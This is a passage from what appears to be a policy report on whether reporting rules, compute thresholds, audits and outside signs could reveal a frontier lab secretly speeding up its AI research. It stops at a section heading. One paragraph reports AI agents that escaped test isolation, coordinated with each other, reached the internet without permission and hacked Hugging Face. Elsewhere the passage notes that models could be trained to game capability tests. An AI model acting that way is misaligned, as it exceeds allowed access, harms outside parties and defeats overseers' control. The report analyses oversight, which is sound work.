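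| Rule and status | What triggers a report | What it contains | Who receives it, and how soon | Would the test case appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked January 2025 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or having a cluster that can perform 10^20 a second | Training plans, security, safety test results, location and size of clusters | Federal government, on a continuing basis | No |
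| US Commerce Department proposal of 2024, never finalized | The same activities, or plans for them within six months | A notice, then answers to officials' questions | Commerce Department, every quarter, with answers in 30 days | Only if officials asked |
| California's SB 53, in force | Being a developer of this size | Summary of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Only if the lab counted it as a catastrophic risk |
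| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Being a developer of this size with a model in New York | Much the same summary, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every quarter | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | An independent audit, among other duties | Auditors, every year from 2028 | Possibly, but late |
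| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Training a model with more than 10^25 operations, then placing it on the market | A notification, then a detailed report on the model | European Commission, within two weeks for the notification | Possibly, if internal use counts |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Being a large frontier developer | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Commerce Department, periodically | As in California |
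| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress | A model showing, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research | A report on the model, even if it is only for internal use | Federal government | Probably, depending on "unprompted" |

No rule now in force would clearly require the lab to report that its research had sped up. Officials might learn of it from the state summaries or an EU report, but the lab would have considerable influence over whether they did.

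### The lapsed federal rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster at one site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision labs commonly use for training, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, such a cluster would take about 29 days to reach the training threshold.

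The government began privately collecting information from labs in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress. The lab in the test case has no new cluster to declare. It would have to report another large training run, but not how much faster the research behind that run had become.

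The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024, which it never finalized, was more promising because officials could have followed each quarterly notice with questions about how the lab was developing its models. An official who asked in mid-April whether AI systems had sped up the lab's research could have had an answer by mid-May, by which time the lab would have been working at the faster pace for more than four months.

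### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A lab that releases no new frontier models therefore does not have to publish this report.

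The lab would still have to give the state a confidential summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the duty most likely to reveal the test case. By the time a summary arrived at the end of March, the lab would have made six months' progress in three. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A lab could double its pace of research, honestly judge that such an incident was no more likely than before, and leave the faster pace out of its summary.

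Whether a lab's summaries mentioned rapid self-improvement would depend largely on its own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers dramatic acceleration by AI, so Anthropic would probably discuss the subject in its summaries. A lab with no such policy would have less reason to mention it. Officials would also find the summaries hard to check. Kwon and Casper note that the law does not require labs to hand over the underlying evaluation data and provides no independent way to verify their claims.

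Under SB 53, companies are also expected to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". Between summaries, each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it could be much more capable, even though the company considered each change immaterial. The same problem would arise if research sped up slightly every week.

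Incident reports would not help in the test case, because a lab that is only working faster has had no incident to report. Labs have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fist and colleagues say that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose what a group of its AI agents did in 2026. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other. Chan and colleagues describe how they coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

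An employee might be a better source. California protects staff who report certain dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Kwon and Casper explain that the protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without those duties who noticed that colleagues' experiments were finishing twice as fast might not be protected. To qualify, the researcher would also need a reasonable belief that the work was catastrophically dangerous or illegal.

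New York's law is nearly identical to California's, except that it has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers and adds a register. Large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to ask. The register won't show which models those companies use internally, or how capable the models are. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

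The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, at least a year after the research in the test case sped up. They might reveal the speedup if the auditors examined how the lab used its models internally, but an auditor who only checked that the lab had followed its own safety framework might find nothing wrong.

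### The European Union

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model could pose a systemic risk. The lab in the test case would have passed this threshold long ago. A notification about its next model would identify the model but not show how quickly the lab had developed it.

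The code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes two relevant requirements for the report that signatories must write about each model. They must describe how they use the model to develop other models, and outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. An official who read those answers carefully could learn a lot about automated research.

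It is unclear whether a lab would have to write this report about a model it kept to itself. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying the system for their own use there. Pistillo concludes that this arguably covers internal deployment. A lab whose Paris staff used the model would be more likely to be covered than one that kept its model in California, unless people in the EU used the California model's output.

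The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. A lab could argue that an automated AI researcher fits this description. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover a system that speeds up the development of commercial products, and Pistillo treats it as one of the hardest parts of the question.

Even if the Act applies, a company does not have to submit the detailed report until it places a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper therefore expect officials to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. But they also cite a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model built into a system in service "should be considered to be placed on the market". If officials took this literally, the company would seem to have to submit the detailed report for such a model,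 even if it stayed internal. The company would then have to update the report when the model's capabilities changed materially, though it would be the first to judge which changes were material.

McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* reports that EU amendments approved in June 2026 delay certain rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, and also delay watermarking requirements. It lists no delay to the duties on large general-purpose models. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) describes August 2026 as the point when the leading companies moved from voluntary compliance to mandatory rules.

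### Bills and agreements in Washington

Congress has considered several federal replacements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The act's report on internal use would be much like California's, so it would have the same weakness in the test case.

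The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the test case better. In the language quoted by Fist and colleagues, it would cover a model used internally if the model had shown, "when unprompted", that it could automate AI research or speed it up materially, including in ways that might make development much faster. The word "unprompted" might let the lab avoid reporting. If researchers had told their agents to speed up the work, the lab could say the models had only done as they were asked.

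A third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). An official with this access could probably find evidence of the acceleration. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a lab that used its model only internally might give them no reason to ask. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment outside the company, which would not affect a lab that had no plans to release anything.

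None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. In a November report, Apollo Research still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal.

A federal law could also leave officials with less information than they have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress cancelled the state summaries before federal reports had begun, officials would receive neither for a time.

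The US government also has a 30-day early access program for new models. Fist and colleagues mention it as a way to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers can use the same capabilities. If the program covers the 30 days before a release, a lab that released nothing would have no reason to take part.

### What a training compute threshold misses

Most of these rules use a training compute threshold to trigger a report or to decide which companies are covered. The threshold applies to the operations that go into a single model, so research that speeds up on a fixed stock of chips can involve a great deal of computing that never counts toward it.

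OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. At 40% of top speed, they would perform 3 × 10^25 operations a day. They would take a little over three days to perform 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold, and would perform about 27 times that many in a 90-day quarter. If OpenAI spent the whole quarter on experiments of 10^24 operations each, it could run about 2,700 of them, each at 1% of the threshold.

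Inference doesn't count toward the training total. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate 10^13 tokens a day. At that rate, the model would perform 10^26 operations every 50 days, and it could work as an automated researcher for a year without adding anything to the training total.

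Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful over time. Suppose a certain level of capability takes 10^27 operations to reach today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same capability would take less than 10^26 operations after about 25 months. In the test case, where efficiency grows ninefold each year, this would happen after about 13 months. A less well-known company that copied the methods could then train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

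The lab would still be above the reporting threshold, but an official who looked only at the number of operations it reported would learn little about its progress. After a year at the faster pace, a new model trained with 10^27 operations would be as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10^27 operations the year before.

### What thresholds do well

The best argument for thresholds is that officials can measure them. The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips the lab uses, how fast they work and for how long. A lab knows the rough number before the run starts, and officials can check it against the lab's chip purchases and power use. It would be much harder to agree on whether a model is dangerous, or whether a company has started to use it "extensively".

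A reporting threshold also identifies which labs to watch. A lab that could accelerate a great deal on compute it already has must have a lot of compute to begin with, so a rule based on size would probably cover every likely candidate. It would exempt universities and small companies from reporting on research that raises no concern. Without such a rule, the Department of Energy would have a lot of trouble finding the right company.

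A law can use compute to decide which companies must report, then require them to report something else, since the amount of compute doesn't show what a lab is doing with it. SB 53 already works this way, because a company large enough to be covered must report on internal use even in a quarter when it trains nothing new. The law's weakness is in what it requires companies to report.

Kwon and Casper suggest another kind of threshold, based on cumulative inference compute. This would detect versions of the test case in which the lab moved machines from customers to research agents, because internal inference would rise even though total compute stayed the same. It would not detect a change in which the agents only became better at their work. The lab would also have to separate its own use from its customers', which an outsider can't easily check.

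Chan and colleagues would require the strongest reporting from companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some meaningful level of it. A capability threshold like this is closer to the concern, but somebody has to run the tests, and companies might train their models to do well or badly on them. Officials could use a compute threshold to list companies and a capability test to decide which ones need closer attention.

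### Asking about the pace of research

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research center, finds that existing transparency laws do not focus on how much of AI research has been automated. Most of what outsiders know comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view of the mandatory rules and propose that labs send governments and outside auditors a standard set of figures, including the share of research that AI systems do and how fast algorithms are improving.

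The second figure would reveal the test case directly. Over three months, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by about 24% at the old pace and about 42% at the new one. Quarterly figures would be noisy, and a lab could improve its models in ways that a single measure of efficiency missed, but the form would at least cover what had changed.

Apollo Research's proposal is mainly about control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer from people to AI agents of research work, the checking of that work, and decisions about it. It reports that labs disclose handoff voluntarily and sporadically, each by its own measures, and that published model reports cover individual models at release, not how the company does its research. The paper proposes that a federal AI center set up a task force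 to quickly write a common standard, with confidential reports to the government and independent checks.

Pistillo and colleagues would measure, among other things, how well human reviewers catch agents' mistakes and how much compute agents can use without permission. These figures would tell officials a lot about whether people still controlled the research. They would be less reliable for the test case, because a lab could double its pace while people still made every important decision, or hand over more decisions to its agents without getting any faster. To judge both control and speed, officials would need Chan and colleagues' figures as well.

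OpenAI supports a public version of such a rule. In September 2026 it said that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make labs publish this progress. OpenAI added that it had to balance transparency against security and its proprietary information, which leaves room for disagreement about what it would publish.

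OpenAI's own publications show that regular reporting is possible. By November its research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor, up from 3.1 in mid-August. OpenAI also reported that month on how its researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a general capability index. But it chose what to measure, and could stop publishing just when the numbers became most interesting. A legal duty to report would make that harder, and would also apply to competitors that have published much less.

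Fist and colleagues want labs to publish most of the same information but would not legally require it. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. This is partly because they think any new regulation should be hard to misuse and should impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small. But they also argue that the commercial sensitivity is manageable and that the public interest in individual companies' automation is extraordinary. Those arguments seem to support mandatory disclosure at least as well as voluntary disclosure.

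### Auditors and inspectors

A lab could fill in any of these forms incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check companies' safety and security claims. The auditors could examine how a company allocates its compute, read its internal records and interview staff. They would also look at internal deployment, and would assess the company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

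Auditors with this access would have a good chance of noticing the test case, since staff would probably mention that the lab's research had doubled in speed. But the audits are meant to check safety and security, and the pace of research is not one of the four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues list. An auditor who learned of the acceleration might have no obvious place to report it unless the lab had made a claim about it or the terms of the audit included it.

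The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but neither of the top two levels is technically and organizationally feasible yet. A lab determined to hide an acceleration might therefore still succeed.

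Pistillo and colleagues give an example of how voluntary access can be inadequate. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers. The assessors had also planned to verify how much compute the company used for safety, but this check was dropped partway through. It would have been one of the more useful checks for an outsider, since it concerned how the lab allocated its compute.

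Annual audits also have a timing problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. In the test case, an auditor who finished in December 2026 and returned a year later would find the lab had made two years' progress.

Embedding auditors in certain companies, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would shorten the delay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal bank examiners work similarly. Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, place staff inside frontier labs and receive at least $84 million a year. An inspector who attended research meetings could hear about the test case within days, whether or not the lab considered it a catastrophic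 risk.

For now, the quickest way to learn that a lab's research has sped up is probably to have a person in the building. Technical monitoring might eventually be a less intrusive option. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests research into secure infrastructure that would let authorities follow internal uses of AI above a regulatory threshold.

### Secrecy, burden and misuse

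Labs have good reasons to keep their research secret. Kwon and Casper accept that evaluation results and details of internal use can be valuable trade secrets, and that a government might leak them, lose them to hackers or have to release them under transparency laws. But they point out that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators sensitive information under confidentiality rules. A report that research had doubled in speed would also reveal much less than one that explained how.

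Disclosing the speed alone could still be dangerous. If rival governments are prepared to sabotage a project that gets too far ahead, as AI Frontiers' article on deterrence argued, a public report could prompt an attack. It could also lead competitors to cut corners to catch up. These are reasons to send the most sensitive figures to officials first, though the public would then have to trust officials to act on them.

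A reporting rule would cost OpenAI little if it only required putting figures the company already publishes into a standard form, but a high-assurance audit would take much more time and money. The harder problem for Kwon and Casper is how to define internal use. A narrow exemption for research could create excessive paperwork for ordinary experiments, while a broad one would let a lab describe its entire automated workforce as an experiment. Applying the rule only to a handful of very large companies would reduce the cost, but the rule would still need a definition of internal use.

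The most serious objection is that governments could misuse the rules, especially rules that let officials intervene as well as watch. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favored one. Officials might also use what they learned to pressure a lab for political reasons. Confidential reports make misuse easier in one respect, because nobody outside the agency can see whether it treats companies equally.

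Lawmakers could reduce that risk by separating the power to receive reports from the power to stop research, and by giving the figures to more than one body. SB 53 already allows California officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A reporting law could also require regular briefings for a legislative committee that includes the opposition. The committee could not prevent every abuse, but an agency would find it harder to ignore a warning, or to use one against a single company, if its political opponents had read the same report.

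## Telling acceleration apart from ordinary growth

An observer who never sees a lab's confidential reports can still study its chip orders, satellite images of its sites, its published accounts and its announcements. Almost any sign of acceleration in these sources could also come from a lab that was simply selling more, so the observer has to decide how much each sign should raise their suspicion.

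### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Say the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is accelerating, which is odds of 1 to 19. The lab then doubles its order for chips. If an accelerating lab would do this with probability 0.9 and a lab growing normally with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The observer's suspicion rises only to about 6%. (These probabilities are illustrative, as are the others in this section.)

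The 0.7 is high because doubling is normal. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of frontier labs grows two- to threefold. A lab whose share of the world's chips stayed constant would double its stock about every seven months.

The observer would need 12 independent signs as strong as the doubled order to raise a 5% suspicion to about 50%. Real signs are not independent, because a single decision to expand can lead to a chip order, a new building and a funding round. Together, those three should count as little more than one sign.

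How a lab uses its compute is more informative than how much it has. Suppose the observer learns that the lab has moved a large part of its compute to internal inference. If the probability of this is 0.5 when a lab is accelerating and 0.05 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability that the lab is accelerating rises from 5% to about 34%. Half of all accelerating labs would never show this sign, but it is much better evidence than the doubled order because ordinary growth rarely produces it.

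How a lab uses its compute may also change more than its total compute does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labor a lab needs to double its overall pace of progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if it grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. A lab could make this change without unusual growth in its total compute. Better models would supply some of the added labor, so internal inference might grow by less than nine times.

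The 0.05 is the least reliable number in the example, because research agents are becoming normal too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. If most labs go through a similar change, the probability of seeing it without an acceleration might be 0.3, and the suspicion would rise only to 8%. The observer would therefore learn more by comparing a lab with its rivals in the same months than with its own past.

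### Four measures of resources

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, four of which concern a lab's resources. The sensitivity ratings in the table come from the paper.

| Metric | What would suggest automation | What else could cause it | How sensitive it is | Whether an outsider can estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | More internal inference, especially compared with inference for customers | More efficient models, market conditions, pressure from investors | High | Roughly, from spending, but without the detail |
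| Capital share (compute as a percentage of research spending) | A rising share | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste | Moderate | Partly, if the lab publishes accounts |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy | Moderate to high | The number, from sites such as LinkedIn |
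| Compute efficiency | A faster fall in the compute needed for a given test score | Better data, bigger training runs, flawed tests | Low to moderate | Poorly, since many labs stopped publishing their training compute in 2024 |

The distribution of compute is the most useful of the four. A lab that doubles its customers needs more inference for them but not for itself, so comparing internal with external inference helps to separate automation from growth. But staff outside research also use inference, so an observer who knew only the internal total would overestimate how much went to research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output from the company's coding agent grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

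Capital share rises during ordinary growth. A lab that spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If its compute spending triples and its payroll doubles, which would be unremarkable for a frontier lab, the share reaches 86%. Doubling compute spending again, an extra $24 billion a year, would raise the share only to 92%. The share also stays the same if the lab moves research compute from experiments to running AI researchers.

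The number of researchers at a lab is easy to estimate but hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, so a lab might keep hiring until AI systems can do the last tasks that need people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a lab could also disguise a fall in the number of researchers by moving junior ones to unrelated teams, or by dismissing them and saying that it wanted a smaller, more talented staff.

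Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring acceleration, but nobody knows the normal rate well enough to tell when a lab has exceeded it. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include threefold a year for the main training stage, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. A lab whose annual progress rose from threefold to ninefold would still be within the range of estimates for ordinary progress. The measured gain also depends on scale. In a comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute.

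Labs guard such information even when they cooperate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reports to governments could consist of industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets but also hide which lab had changed.

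### Subtracting what customers use

An outsider can try to work out internal inference without the lab's help:

internal use = tokens the lab's inference machines can generate − tokens its customers use

Suppose a lab's inference machines can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly the estimate Chan, Winter and colleagues used for OpenAI. If customers use 8 trillion, 2 trillion are left for internal use.

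Suppose the estimate of capacity could be wrong by 30% in either direction, about the margin that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's chips, and the estimate of customers' use by 20%. Those errors are 3 trillion and 1.6 trillion tokens. If they are independent, the combined error is:

√(3² + 1.6²) = 3.4 trillion

Estimated internal use is then 2 trillion, plus or minus 3.4 trillion, so it could be anywhere from zero to 5.4 trillion. If these are 90% ranges, true internal use would have to reach 5.4 trillion for the observer to have an even chance of noticing anything unusual. For a 95% chance, it would have to reach about 8.4 trillion, which would leave customers with a fifth of what they had before. The observer could then learn of the change from customer complaints.

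Even these margins are optimistic. To estimate capacity, the observer has to know what share of the chips runs trained models and how many tokens each chip generates. To estimate customers' use, they have to convert revenue into tokens. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, and $6 for the smallest, Luna. If half of the revenue from output tokens came from Luna, an observer who assumed it all came from Sol would count only a third of the tokens. Estimating compute instead of tokens would reduce this error, since Luna presumably takes less compute per token, but the observer would then have to guess the lab's profit margin.

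Changes are easier to detect than levels, because an observer who makes the same mistake every quarter will still get the difference between quarters about right. If the errors that are new each quarter are 10% of capacity and 5% of customers' use, the combined error in the change is about 1.1 trillion tokens. A rise in internal use from 2 trillion to a little over 3 trillion would then have an even chance of being detected. That rise is 11% of the lab's inference capacity, a shift that an accelerating lab could easily make.

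Better software can make this comparison inaccurate, because it changes how much each chip produces. OpenAI says it gets more output from the same hardware through better scheduling and caching, among other methods, and that Sol made some of the improvements by itself. If such improvements raised output by 30% and the lab used all the extra output for research, internal use would rise from 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. An observer who didn't know about the improvements would still calculate 2 trillion.

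The observer could also make the opposite mistake. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Sol 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks. If customers needed a third fewer tokens and didn't ask for more work, their use would fall from 8 trillion to 5.3 trillion. The observer would calculate that internal use had more than doubled, to 4.7 trillion, when in fact some machines were idle.

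OpenAI's published figures suggest that a large change in how researchers work can take up only a small share of a lab's compute spending. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and OpenAI says that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The average must be well above the median. If it was $4,000 and the research organization has 2,000 people, their agents would use $8 million of inference a day, about 6% of the $137 million a day that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute this year. OpenAI's real cost is presumably below the list price, so the true share might be 2% or 3%. An outsider would probably have missed a change of that size. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, notes that the median was near zero in February and rose from around $150 in July to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the later jump came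 when staff got access to the unreleased Astra. Some of the jump could also reflect a higher price per token.

Published accounts, where they exist, spare the observer most of this arithmetic, but they put experiments and AI researchers in the same research total.

### When a lab gives customers less

If a lab rations its customers' access or holds back its best model while its computing capacity grows, it may be using the extra compute to speed up its own research. But labs also do both for several other reasons, so neither is strong evidence of an acceleration.

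One reason labs limit the release of a model is that the government asks them to. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organizations at the request of the US government. The same day, Anthropic got permission to supply Claude Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and agencies, two weeks after the government had made it suspend the model. Another reason is a shortage of compute. OpenAI says demand for models is growing faster than capacity.

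A lab may also prefer research to revenue even if it is far from an intelligence explosion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers that a frontier lab already sells less inference than customers would buy, because it values the compute more for research. If that is normal, the observer can't treat such rationing as evidence that the lab's priorities have changed.

Safety testing is a less convincing explanation for a large shift in compute use. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6 to find weaknesses before release. About 1,000 such chips could do that in a month. If a lab said testing had taken a tenth of its compute, it would be claiming many times that amount.

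If an accelerating lab restricts access with probability 0.4 and an ordinary one with probability 0.2, seeing restricted access raises a 5% suspicion of acceleration to just under 10%. The observer can learn more by checking the lab's explanation. A government can confirm that it asked for a delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, so customers did not have to wait indefinitely. A lab that held its model back for months after the government withdrew its objection would deserve more suspicion. Other explanations are harder to check. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a lab could say its model had learned to cheat on tasks and needed more work, which might well be true.

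A lab can give the true reason for delaying a release and still be accelerating internally. While OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers' average daily output from agents was more than twice the highest level recorded with the previous model. The government had a real reason to limit customers' access, but the limits did not stop OpenAI from using the model for research.

### The cost of a false alarm

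If an alarm justified a suspicion of 34%, about two out of three alarms would be false. An observer who checked five labs every month would make 60 checks a year. If ordinary growth produced the sign in 5% of those checks, there would be about three false alarms a year. At 30%, there would be 18, and officials would soon stop reading them.

Unusual test results can also cause false alarms. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos made about six months' progress in two months on one measure of how long a task AI can complete. He warns that this might be a fluke and that a single result should hardly change the estimate of a trend. Labs release new models often, and some will beat the trend by chance.

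A false alarm could start an expensive investigation, move share prices or push rivals to take more risks. If the alarm came from figures a lab had chosen to publish, the lab would also suffer for its openness. Chan and colleagues worry that companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. A false alarm would give them more reason to do so, leaving later observers with worse data.

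How much suspicion justifies a response depends on what the response costs. If F is the cost of responding when nothing is wrong and M is the cost of failing to respond to a real acceleration, the observer should respond when:

probability of acceleration > F / (F + M)

Asking a lab for its compute figures does little harm. If missing an acceleration would be ten times as bad as making an unnecessary inquiry, officials should ask once the probability of an acceleration passes 9%. The doubled chip order, which puts it at 6%, would not justify asking, but the large shift to internal inference would. Ordering a lab to stop its research does far more harm. If an unnecessary halt would be as bad as a missed acceleration, officials would need a probability above 50%, so the shift alone would not justify a halt. Someone who thought a missed acceleration would be catastrophic could reasonably set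 both thresholds much lower, but would have to accept more false alarms.

Waiting for certainty can also mean missing a warning, even with inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The measurements leave room for disagreement, since METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

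In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call relying on indirect signs from outside "far less reliable" than monitoring by the labs themselves. They recommend that decision-makers choose concrete triggers in advance, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research, which makes it harder to explain away each new sign. Only the lab can measure that percentage, so outsiders could use a trigger they can observe, such as when a lab that has been publishing its compute allocation stops without giving a reason.

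## Comparing outside signs with what was known inside

The probabilities in those examples were invented, because there is no long record of accelerating labs from which to estimate them. In a few cases, though, outsiders could see some of a project's resources and later learned what had happened inside it. The most useful case is Anthropic, where an outside group spent eleven weeks in 2026 measuring how much the lab's progress had sped up.

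### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

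According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence readers can see is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

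| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

If the main analysis is right, Anthropic made almost two years' progress in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out a speedup of only 10%.

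METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. But its models now score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which could hide some of their recent progress.

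### How much of the gain came from AI

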